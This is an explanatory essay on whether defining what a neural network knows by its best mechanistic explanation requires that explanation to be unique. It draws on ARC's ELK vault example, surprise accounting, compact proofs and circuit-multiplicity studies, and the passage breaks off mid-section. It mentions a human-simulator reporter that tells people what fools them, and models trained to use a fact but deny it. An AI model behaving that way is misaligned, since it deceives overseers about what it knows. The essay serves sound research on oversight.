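# Whether defining a neural network's knowledge by the best explanation of its predictions requires that explanation to be unique

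## Defining what a network knows by explaining its predictions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit the data, but nobody writes down what the finished network has learned. People still say that a network knows that Paris is the capital of France, or that a chess move loses the queen. Whether such a claim is true matters in practice, because a network may compute something that its users would badly want to know but that never appears in its output.

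One proposal for defining exactly what a network knows uses the best explanation of its predictions, meaning the best account of how its weights and inputs produce them. The network knows a fact if, on that account, it computes the fact and uses it. This definition has a gap, because two explanations may be equally good but differ on whether the network computes the fact, which leaves no single best explanation. The question is whether the definition needs one.

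### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. It has cameras and too many locks, doors and other devices for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes what the camera shows now and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence of actions whose video looks good.

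A plan can look good on camera but be bad, for example if its actions swap the diamond for a fake or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond in an empty room. In both cases, an accurate predictor outputs a video of a diamond, which is correct because that is what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues still find it natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They argue that it could not otherwise have predicted the video correctly once the video stopped matching the room.

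That argument is already an inference to the best explanation. The natural explanation of the network's accuracy is that it worked out what would happen to the diamond. But it might instead have learned that certain sequences of actions go with certain pixels, and contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or its absence. The network would produce the same video either way, so the video is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

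More than one explanation can fit the same predictions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but they may equally fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could rule out one of them, but the remaining rule would still only describe the network's behaviour, without identifying what inside the network produces it. Budding, adapting an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies, proposes looking inside the network for a common cause. A network that answers "Paris" to many different prompts about the Eiffel Tower may use one internal mechanism for all of them, or it may have memorised each prompt separately, and the outputs would be identical. Researchers can distinguish these cases by intervening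 on the network, because altering a shared mechanism changes every Eiffel Tower answer, while altering a memorised entry changes only one. Budding cites experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited such an association in a language model and the change carried over to reworded prompts, and considers this evidence convincing but preliminary.

Getting a network to report what it knows is hard when its users cannot check the answers. Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to attach a second output, a reporter, that answers questions in words, and to train it on easy cases where people can see what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator reads the predictor's internal variables and converts them into human terms; if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator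 searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video. On the easy cases, the two give the same answers and have the same loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ in cases where a person would be fooled, and those are the cases where the owner of the vault needs the answer.

Researchers still pose the problem in these terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates it with the same pair of reporters and cites results suggesting that relevant knowledge is often present in a model before it appears reliably in its outputs. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* deliberately creates a mismatch between what a model knows and what it says, using models that use a fact but deny it when asked. A second model, the auditor, has to guess the secret.

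### What the ELK report means by "knowledge"

All of this depends on what it means for the predictor to know something. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition and do not really expect one before somebody solves the problem. Until then, they write, human judgment is the ultimate arbiter. They offer informal criteria for showing that a proposed solution to ELK fails. A critic shows this by describing a case in which the model gives the worse of two answers although it knew the other was better, and the criteria are signs that it knew.

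Several of the criteria ensure that the question is fair. It must concern something definite in the real world, with effects that people roughly understand, and the two answers must be far apart. The central criteria require that some feature of the network's computation be robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation cause the network to achieve a lower loss. They also require that, on the particular input being considered, the network's output do much better than it would have if the worse answer were true, and that it do so because of the same feature.

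In the vault example, some pattern of activations would have to track whether the camera shows the real room, and the predictor would have to forecast tampered videos better because of it. On the night of the theft, this pattern would have to have led to the correct forecast. A pattern that correlated with tampering but did not affect the output would not meet the criteria.

Christiano and colleagues do not present these as necessary conditions. They also allow that a case might satisfy all of them and still intuitively seem like one where the model did not know, and they admit that they cannot test for the conditions in an arbitrary situation. They proceed anyway because every existing approach to ELK fails in cases where there is little doubt about what the model knows. They expect the field to have made significant progress by the time someone has a method whose failures are all debatable,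 so they set the unclear cases aside. For instance, they would not accept a counterexample in which people who blame influenza on miasma question an AI that models viruses, because the human concept is too vague to determine a right answer.

This policy is sensible for refuting proposals, where one clear failure is enough. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular network knows a particular fact, since that case may well be unclear. But the criteria depend on what causes the network's success, which is what an explanation should identify, so one can try to define knowledge in terms of explanation.

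### The definition as a schema

Let *M* be a network and *D* a dataset of inputs. Let *E* be a set of candidate explanations of *M*'s predictions on *D*, and let *s* be a score that assigns each explanation a number, lower being better. The score might be, for example, the number of bits of surprise that the predictions still hold for someone who has the explanation. Let *P* be a fact. Then:

*M* knows *P*, relative to *D*, if and only if the explanation in *E* with the lowest score supports *P*.

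This is a schema because each choice of *E* and *s* yields a different definition. It assumes that *P* is true and specifies only what must hold of the network. Some philosophers would not call this knowledge even if the network met the definition. Budding notes that people often tie knowledge to justified true belief with conceptual content, and that an internal structure can guide behaviour without being a belief or involving any concepts. Budding sets that dispute aside, and the schema can be used without settling it. The vault's owner cares about whether the network computes the diamond's absence and relies on it.

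The explanations in *E* have to be of the right kind. Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, distinguishes two ways to explain why a predictor shows a diamond staying put from one frame to the next. A *teleological* explanation says the network predicts stable diamonds because training made it match reality, where diamonds are stable. A *mechanistic* explanation ignores where the network came from and traces how its weights, given the distribution of inputs, produce that pattern of predictions. Two networks with the same outputs can have very different mechanistic explanations. A simple predictor might represent the diamond as a basic object with a built-in tendency to persist, whereas in a predictor that simulates physics, the diamond's persistence would follow from the way light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

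The schema needs mechanistic explanations because it must distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. The same training on the same labels could produce either, so a teleological explanation would fit both equally well.

Mechanistic explanation has no settled definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the explanations produced by mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal workings, as being about the model itself, referring to things really present in it, tracing causes, and being falsifiable. Xu, in an interview with Filan (2023), describes a mechanism as something close to an argument that makes it obvious why a system does what it does. Neither description is precise enough to settle whether a given candidate belongs in *E*. Christiano conceded in 2022 that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no adequate notion of explanation,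 and ARC's later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still uses "mechanistic" without a clear definition. It provisionally takes the term to rule out assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

An explanation *supports* the attribution of *P* if, under that explanation, the network computes *P* and uses it in its predictions. It *denies* the attribution if the network either does not compute *P* or computes it without using it. It is *silent* if it leaves the matter open. Suppose *P* is that the diamond is gone. An explanation supports *P* if it traces the predicted video to an internal variable for what is on the pedestal, with a value meaning "fake". An explanation denies *P* if it traces the same video to stored associations between actions and pixels, and the network has no such variable under that explanation. An explanation is silent if it describes how the last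 few layers compose the picture but does not explain the earlier layers. The requirement that the network use *P* as well as compute it carries over from the ELK report's requirement that the correlation lower the loss.

Deciding that an explanation supports *P* takes some interpretation, because a mechanistic explanation describes weights and activations, and somebody has to judge that one of its variables stands for the diamond. Ramana Kumar, commenting on Christiano's post, warned that what looks like "object permanence" in the explanation could be a group of circuits that behaves like object permanence on the training data but does not represent it. Christiano replied that he could not find a concrete case in which this would let a theft pass as normal. He tentatively thought that none exists, but asked others to try to find one.

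### "The" explanation and "an" explanation

The schema refers to *the* explanation with the lowest score, so it works only if exactly one explanation has that score. Suppose that two explanations, *a* and *b*, each leave 400 bits of surprise, and that every other candidate leaves more. According to *a*, the network tracks what stands on the pedestal, but according to *b*, it does not. The schema then doesn't determine whether *M* knows that the diamond is gone. Nothing in the choice of *M*, *D*, *E* and *s* guarantees that a single explanation will have the lowest score. Explanations are *tied* if they share the lowest score, or if their scores differ by less than a stated tolerance and no other explanation has a lower score.

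The schema picks the best explanation by score, and two explanations may score equally well even if only one is right. There may be a fact about which one is right if the explanation is already in the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes roughly this view, holding that a trained network that generalises contains explanations and that the researcher's task is to uncover them.

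In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who has returned to ARC describes the hope of finding "a single explanation" for a whole network, with about as many parameters as the network itself. "Single" here means that one explanation would serve for typical questions about the network, instead of a new one for each question. A second explanation of the same size and quality could also exist, so this use of "single" does not imply uniqueness either.

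According to Kumar's comments, Christiano's approach counts a predictor as knowing *P* if "there is a mechanistic explanation" of its outputs that begins by assuming *P* within the predictor's model of the world. On this wording, one such explanation is enough, whatever the others imply about *P*. The wording doesn't score explanations, so ties between them don't matter.

Kumar meant this as a criticism. A counterexample to the approach would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that a diamond will look safe and knows that it is not safe, while the usual explanation of safe-looking forecasts still applies. If knowing that the diamond is unsafe rules out the usual explanation by definition, no such case can arise and nothing could refute the approach. Christiano answered that one can still look for cases where people would intuitively say that a model knows the difference between two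 mechanisms, even though no explanation separates them. He added that "know" is only an intermediate step, which one can skip if it causes trouble. This answer is reasonable but limited. A clear case that the definition got wrong would count against it, but testing for such cases properly requires a settled notion of explanation, which ARC lacked.

Keeping the schema requires a rule for ties for the best explanation, and there are four options. The first is to require uniqueness, attributing knowledge only when a single explanation has the best score. The second is the *every rule*, under which a network knows *P* only if every tied explanation supports *P*. The third is the *any rule*, under which support from one tied explanation is enough. This keeps Kumar's "there is" but limits it to the best explanations. The fourth is to fix a *reference explanation* of the network's behaviour on trusted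 data and check whether it also covers each new case. Mechanistic anomaly detection does this to flag cases where a network behaves as usual for unusual reasons.

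## Scoring explanations and deciding when two are equally good

Whether two explanations tie depends on four choices: which behaviour of the network to explain, which dataset to use, what language to write the explanations in, and how to score them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar list, and treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network. Once a researcher has fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanations are best, though several may be equally good.

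Explanations that serve different purposes don't compete. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible only if they serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### A network with two routes

A small invented network makes the choices concrete. Two cameras watch the pedestal in the vault. Input *a* is 1 if the first camera shows the diamond and 0 otherwise, and input *b* does the same for the second camera. The output is 1 if the cameras disagree. The network works this out twice:

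- Route A computes (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*).
- Route B computes (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*).

A final OR gate combines the routes to give the output.

| *a* | *b* | *a* and not *b* | *b* and not *a* | Route A | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | Route B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
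| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If an experimenter sets either Route A or Route B to 0, the other route still produces the right output on all four inputs. So either route alone explains the output. Because the routes compute different intermediate facts, a tie between them could affect what the network counts as knowing.

Whether they tie depends first on the behaviour to be explained. If it is only the output for each input, either route alone explains it completely, so they tie. If the explanation must cover the whole network, including what happens when someone changes its internal values, neither route alone is enough. Forcing Route A to 1 makes the output 1 on every input, but an explanation with only Route B predicts 0 when the cameras agree. Forcing Route B to 1 shows in the same way that an explanation with only Route A is wrong. Only an explanation with both routes gets every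 case right, so there is no longer a tie for best.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this for an even simpler network, in which two internal nodes copy the same input and an OR gate combines them. If only the output needs explaining, either node alone explains it with zero error, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out the pair but leaves a tie between the single nodes. Swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. If the explanation must also answer questions about interventions, only the one with both nodes remains. More generally, if at least one admissible explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only remove explanations from the tie.

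That is a reason to set a demanding standard for explanations. In a large network, though, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. The result can also depend on the kind of intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with resampling, which replaces their values with values from other inputs, and the two tests disagreed completely about the same neurons. The camera network shows how this can happen. Route B passes as a full explanation when Route A is set to 0. But resampling gives Route A its value from a randomly chosen input, which is 1 half the time, and then the output is wrong whenever the cameras agree.

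The dataset can also change the result. If it has no example in which both cameras show the diamond, the cameras disagree exactly when at least one shows it. The single gate *a* or *b* from Route B then explains every output and is simpler than either route. Adding one example with the diamond on both cameras rules out this explanation.

Explanations of a language model that tie on one set of prompts may not tie on a reworded set. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the substitute networks that researchers train to express a model's activations as a short list of labelled features. In one example, paraphrasing a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed the most active features to ones about workplace culture. Across five models, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the original and new top 20 features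 to between 27% and 70% in the worst-affected layer. Some of this may be a real change in what the model computes, since GPT-2's own next-word prediction also changed for 21% of these edits. Either way, the dataset has to be chosen before the explanations are scored.

### The language of description

Simplicity is a natural way to rank explanations that fit equally well, and one can measure a logic circuit's simplicity by counting its gates. Including the final OR gate would add one to the count for each route alone, so the table leaves it out of those rows.

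| Explanation | Two-input gates | NOT gates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A alone | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Route B alone | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both routes and the final OR | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Which route scores better depends on how we count gates, even though the network is the same. If we count only two-input gates, the routes tie at 3. If we also count NOT gates, Route B wins with 4 to Route A's 5. Route A wins if we treat "*x* and not *y*" as a single gate and add one for each kind of gate an explanation uses, because a reader needs a definition of each kind. Route A then has three gates of two kinds, for a total of 5, and Route B has three gates of three kinds, for a total of 6.

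Any measure of an explanation's length favors some explanations over others. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses "complexity measure" and "description language" interchangeably, because giving every item a length in bits amounts to choosing a code for the items. At most 2^*k* items can have a length of *k* bits or less, so a language that makes some explanations short has to make others long. The paper breaks ties for the shortest description with a fixed rule. This is fine for a learning algorithm, which only has to output some predictor that fits its data. In a definition of knowledge, such a rule would be arbitrary, because what a network knows could then depend on the alphabetical order of its explanations.

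*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that the best explanation also depends on which concepts the interpreter starts with and what the interpreter wants to do with it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes the network's components and wiring, and its length depends only on the network. The second relates those components to human concepts, and its length varies from reader to reader. Two explanations could therefore tie for one engineer and not for another. This is acceptable if the aim is to help the engineer, but it is awkward for the vault, where the predictor's knowledge should not change when somebody else reads its weights.

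### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score in bits:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of free choices in it, or how many things about the network had to turn out as described for no apparent reason. The second term is the surprise that remains for someone who has the explanation. The score needs both terms because, if only the remaining surprise counted, an explanation that listed every output would always get the best possible score, 0 bits. When the explanation's own surprise also counts, the list scores worse than an explanation that uses a regularity, provided the regularity saves more bits than it takes to state. If there is no such regularity, as may happen when a network has memorised its data,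 ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Each half of the circuit is a tree of seven two-input gates that reads all the inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. How surprising this is depends on what one has noticed about the circuit.

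**No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, which makes 256 bits.

**The final OR gate.** An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. Each TRUE output then carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, so the total is 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern across the two halves of the circuit. Every gate input in one half has a counterpart in the other. In the layer nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. In every later layer, either both have one or neither does. Counterparts therefore tend to take opposite values. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation would start at −1 and halve with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final OR gate. This raises the chance of a TRUE output from 0.75 to 0.78125.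 Stating the pattern takes 15 bits for 15 pairs, plus the 1 bit for the final gate, and the total is about 107.17.

**The pattern of all gates.** Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating AND and OR, one half therefore computes the negation of the other. One half always outputs TRUE, so the final OR gate does too. Describing the seven pairs of gates takes 7 more bits, and no surprise remains.

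| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT-gate explanation beats the final-gate explanation by less than a tenth of a bit, although the first describes 15 matched pairs and the second describes a single gate. A small change in the coding scheme could reverse this ranking. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. If the code used one more bit to indicate that a pattern of NOT gates follows, the final-gate explanation would be ahead. The score isn't precise enough to support a ranking this close, so a comparison needs a tolerance.

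These two explanations don't tie for best, even with a tolerance, because the 23-bit explanation beats both. But someone who hadn't noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates would have thought they did. ARC could be confident that nothing much better than 23 bits exists because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and attaching a negated copy, so any further structure would be a coincidence. For other cases, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In a trained network, that optimisation is the training, and ARC expects to have to search for explanations in parallel with it. Without such a check, we can only say that two explanations tie for best among those found so far.

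Total surprise is not a useful score for every network. Under the assumptions in ARC's example, either route in the camera network has a total surprise of 9 bits. Three bits specify whether each of its three gates is AND or OR, and six specify whether each of the gates' six inputs has a NOT gate. The routes tie again, but a list of the network's outputs scores better than either, at 4 bits, because there are only four outputs. Gate counts are therefore a better score for this network.

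Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that minimises its own length plus the length of the data given the model. Gauderis and colleagues apply this principle to explanations but do not minimise the sum. Researchers have access to the whole network, so they can measure how far an explanation departs from it. They can therefore first require every part of the explanation to be accurate within a tolerance that the user sets, then choose the simplest explanation that passes. A strict accuracy requirement excludes simple but vague explanations, which can do fairly well on total surprise.

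ARC has since also worked on a different standard, in which an explanation is the input to an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses this standard, and allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this line of work, describes the underlying conjecture that an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. This suggests ranking explanations by how accurate their estimates are for a given amount of computation. Explanations that tie in this ranking may well differ under surprise accounting, and vice versa. The software library *candle-mi 0.1.8* implements both methods for a set of small models from ARC.

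### Compact proofs

Surprise accounting can add its two terms because both are in bits, but some scores have two parts with no common unit. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of a network into proofs that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good proof is short and has a tight bound, meaning that the accuracy it guarantees is close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* treats shortness and tightness as measures of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy, and notes that they trade off against each other.

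Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. The team measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
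|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and needs no understanding of it. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network's computation splits into separate paths, so it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proof also uses how the attention and copying work to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

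The cubic proof guarantees more than the sub-cubic proof, but it is about 16 times as long. The two are incomparable. Neither is better overall, and they are not tied, because a tie would require them to match, within a tolerance, on both length and tightness. In other pairs, one proof is clearly better. When Gross and colleagues left out one mathematical trick, the sub-cubic proof stayed about as long but its guarantee fell to 0.349, so that version is worse. The proofs that no other proof beats on both counts form a Pareto frontier.

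Defining knowledge by the lowest score requires a further rule here, because the proofs on a frontier are not ranked by a single score. The rule could weight length against tightness to produce one score, or it could set a minimum accuracy and select the shortest proof that guarantees it. Counting the whole frontier as best is also possible, but this would include the brute-force proof at one end and the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0% at the other, neither of which describes how the network works.

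Proofs about large networks are hard to make tight because they have to allow for the worst way in which small leftover errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the network's matrices separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct such proofs automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. The resulting bounds are informative for some individual layers but still vacuous for a full model. When every available proof guarantees nothing, all explanations tie on tightness because of the proof method, and we learn little about the network from the tie.

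ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, which assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out structure that connects them. For the same task of finding the largest number, ARC obtained estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. Pointing out further structure can overturn a heuristic argument, so it can also break a tie between two of them.

### Choosing a tolerance

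One has to measure the tolerance from the lowest score, because two scores can both be close to a third without being close to each other. If the tolerance is 1 bit and three explanations score 100, 100.8 and 101.6 bits, each score is within 1 bit of the next, but only the first two explanations tie for best.

The tolerance should at least cover measurement error. Researchers usually estimate scores from a sample of inputs and interventions, so small differences may be noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that cannot be told apart on the evidence, instead of an arbitrary one. More data will shrink that set but will never separate explanations whose true scores are equal.

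When explanations are scored in bits, one explanation's lead over another can be converted to odds. A description of *k* bits corresponds to a probability of 2^−*k*, so a lead of *t* bits corresponds to odds of 2^*t* to 1. The lead of the NOT-gate explanation in ARC's circuit corresponds to odds of about 1.05 to 1, which is hardly a reason to prefer it. A lead of 10 bits would correspond to odds of about 1,000 to 1. These odds are only as reliable as the assumptions behind the code.

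A generous tolerance can allow many more ties, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of descriptions that a code has room for, and the number of possible ties can grow just as fast. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a related result about circuits, the parts of a network that reproduce a behaviour on their own. A large network has so many possible circuits that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output, and if the network's decision has some margin, their predictions are identical. The tolerance in that proof limits how badly a circuit may reproduce the behaviour and is separate from a tolerance on differences in score, but loosening either one makes ties more common.

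The most useful check is to score the same explanations in several encodings that seem equally reasonable. In the camera network, Route A has as many gates as Route B, one more, or one fewer, depending on how one counts. With no tolerance, the routes tie under the first count, Route B is best under the second, and Route A is best under the third, so any attribution of knowledge that depends on the route changes with the count. A tolerance of slightly more than one gate makes the routes tie under all three. In ARC's circuit, a tolerance of a few bits covers minor disagreements about how many bits a gate should add, and the 23-bit explanation is still the only best one. The NOT-gate explanation would tie with it only if the tolerance were above 84 bits, and no small change of encoding could justify that.

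The tolerance should be fixed and stated before anyone sees which explanations support an attribution, because someone who picks it afterwards can often get the verdict they want. A tolerance is badly chosen if rewriting the same explanations in a slightly different code changes the verdict. Sometimes the scores are so close together that this happens at every reasonable tolerance. The scores then don't determine whether the network knows the fact, and choosing a convenient encoding would only hide this.

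## Finding out how many explanations tie

Researchers seldom look for a second explanation once they have one that works. The usual way to find a circuit is to collect examples of a task, average how much each connection matters across them, and keep the connections that matter most. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this procedure assumes a single mechanism for the whole task and cannot return two circuits. So the fact that most papers report only one explanation is poor evidence that ties are rare.

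### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Like the two-camera network, it computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ. An explanation had to give an algorithm made of logic gates and locate it in the network. They searched in two directions, matching the two ways interpretability researchers usually work.

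The first search started from circuits. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit in the network and ran each one on its own, with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right output on all the validation data. They then interpreted each of the 85 one layer at a time. For each neuron, they looked for ways to divide its activations into a low group, read as 0, and a high group, read as 1, so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

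A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows why there are so many interpretations. One neuron in its first layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the boundary between low and high activation is set at −0.003, and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. Both readings fit the activations. Later neurons can also be read in more than one way, so this circuit of five neurons has 24 interpretations.

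The second search started from candidate algorithms. For each one, Méloux and colleagues tested every way of assigning its intermediate gates to neurons. They ran the network on one input, recorded the values of the assigned neurons, and pasted these values into a run on a different input. They then made the corresponding swap in the algorithm. An assignment passed if the network and the algorithm gave the same output after every swap, which is called perfect *interchange intervention accuracy*. For the main example they tried only two algorithms, and found 159 passing assignments in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

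This second test is stricter because it covers interventions as well as ordinary outputs. In the network with the 24-interpretation circuit, the first search found 114,230 interpretations. The second search tested 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed, with 12 assignments in all. The drop is partly due to the shorter list of candidates, but it also fits the earlier point that questions about interventions can break ties, even though four algorithms remain here.

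When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped the densest circuits and ignored gates spread over several neurons.

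Training changed the counts but did not bring them down to one:

- **More tasks.** Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations for each additional gate, up to four gates. Beyond that the change was not statistically significant.
- **Lower loss.** Training to a very low loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. The number of places where each one fitted did not change significantly.
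- **Noisy inputs.** Noise nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but each circuit had many more interpretations. The average total rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

All these explanations tie because the criteria are pass or fail. A score that also rewarded simplicity would leave fewer of them tied, though Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Total surprise is no more useful here than it was for the camera network.

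Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by a narrow section with three neurons per layer. They could search only the narrow section, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part of the network can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either at least 3,209 valid circuits or none.

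They do not insist that explanations be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a network, and they suggest that researchers state such aims openly. For those who do want uniqueness, they doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. They suggest either stricter causal tests, which would also have to justify leaving out parts of the network, or checking each explanation against many criteria. They also say uniqueness may be unattainable, as in mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic entities but make the same predictions.

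The pragmatic answer is little help to the vault's owner, because explanations that predict equally well may differ on whether the predictor computes a particular fact.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The algorithm search above matched gates to neurons directly. Researchers often use a more flexible method, because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. They first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables, and then match those variables to the algorithm's. The map is usually linear because researchers assume that networks store information along directions in the space of activations. But causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, does not require linear maps.

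Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The fit is perfect under every swap of values that real inputs can produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
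- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since a layer's activations identify the input, an unlimited map can look up whatever the algorithm would compute for that input. Since every output is reachable from every layer, the map can then return activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers with exact real-valued weights. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

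Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem, because the method also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then chooses a name. They fitted it to four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly.

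An untrained model has not learned to track the order of names, so it would be false to say that it knows the order because of this fit. The map has learned the task instead. The map failed when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, so part of its success came from memorising how particular names interact with the network, and the tie again depends on the dataset.

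The theorem shows that a score is useless if it ignores the map's complexity, not that trained networks implement every algorithm. A score that counted complexity could separate the cases. In the 410-million-parameter model, the complexity needed for a perfect fit fell as training progressed, and a linear map came close to a perfect fit only at the end. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity should count against a map. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise expect researchers to face a trade-off between a simple map and a close fit.

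*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues more modestly against uniqueness. An interpretation describes a circuit at a chosen level of abstraction, so a circuit has different interpretations at different levels, and the circuit itself is always a trivial one. But fixing the language of description before scoring removes many of these extra candidates.

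### Three accounts of group multiplication

Sometimes two explanations look equally good only because both are incomplete. This happened with small networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, each a way of reordering the objects, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as applying a single one. The networks have one hidden layer, take two permutations *a* and *b*, and output the combination *ab*.

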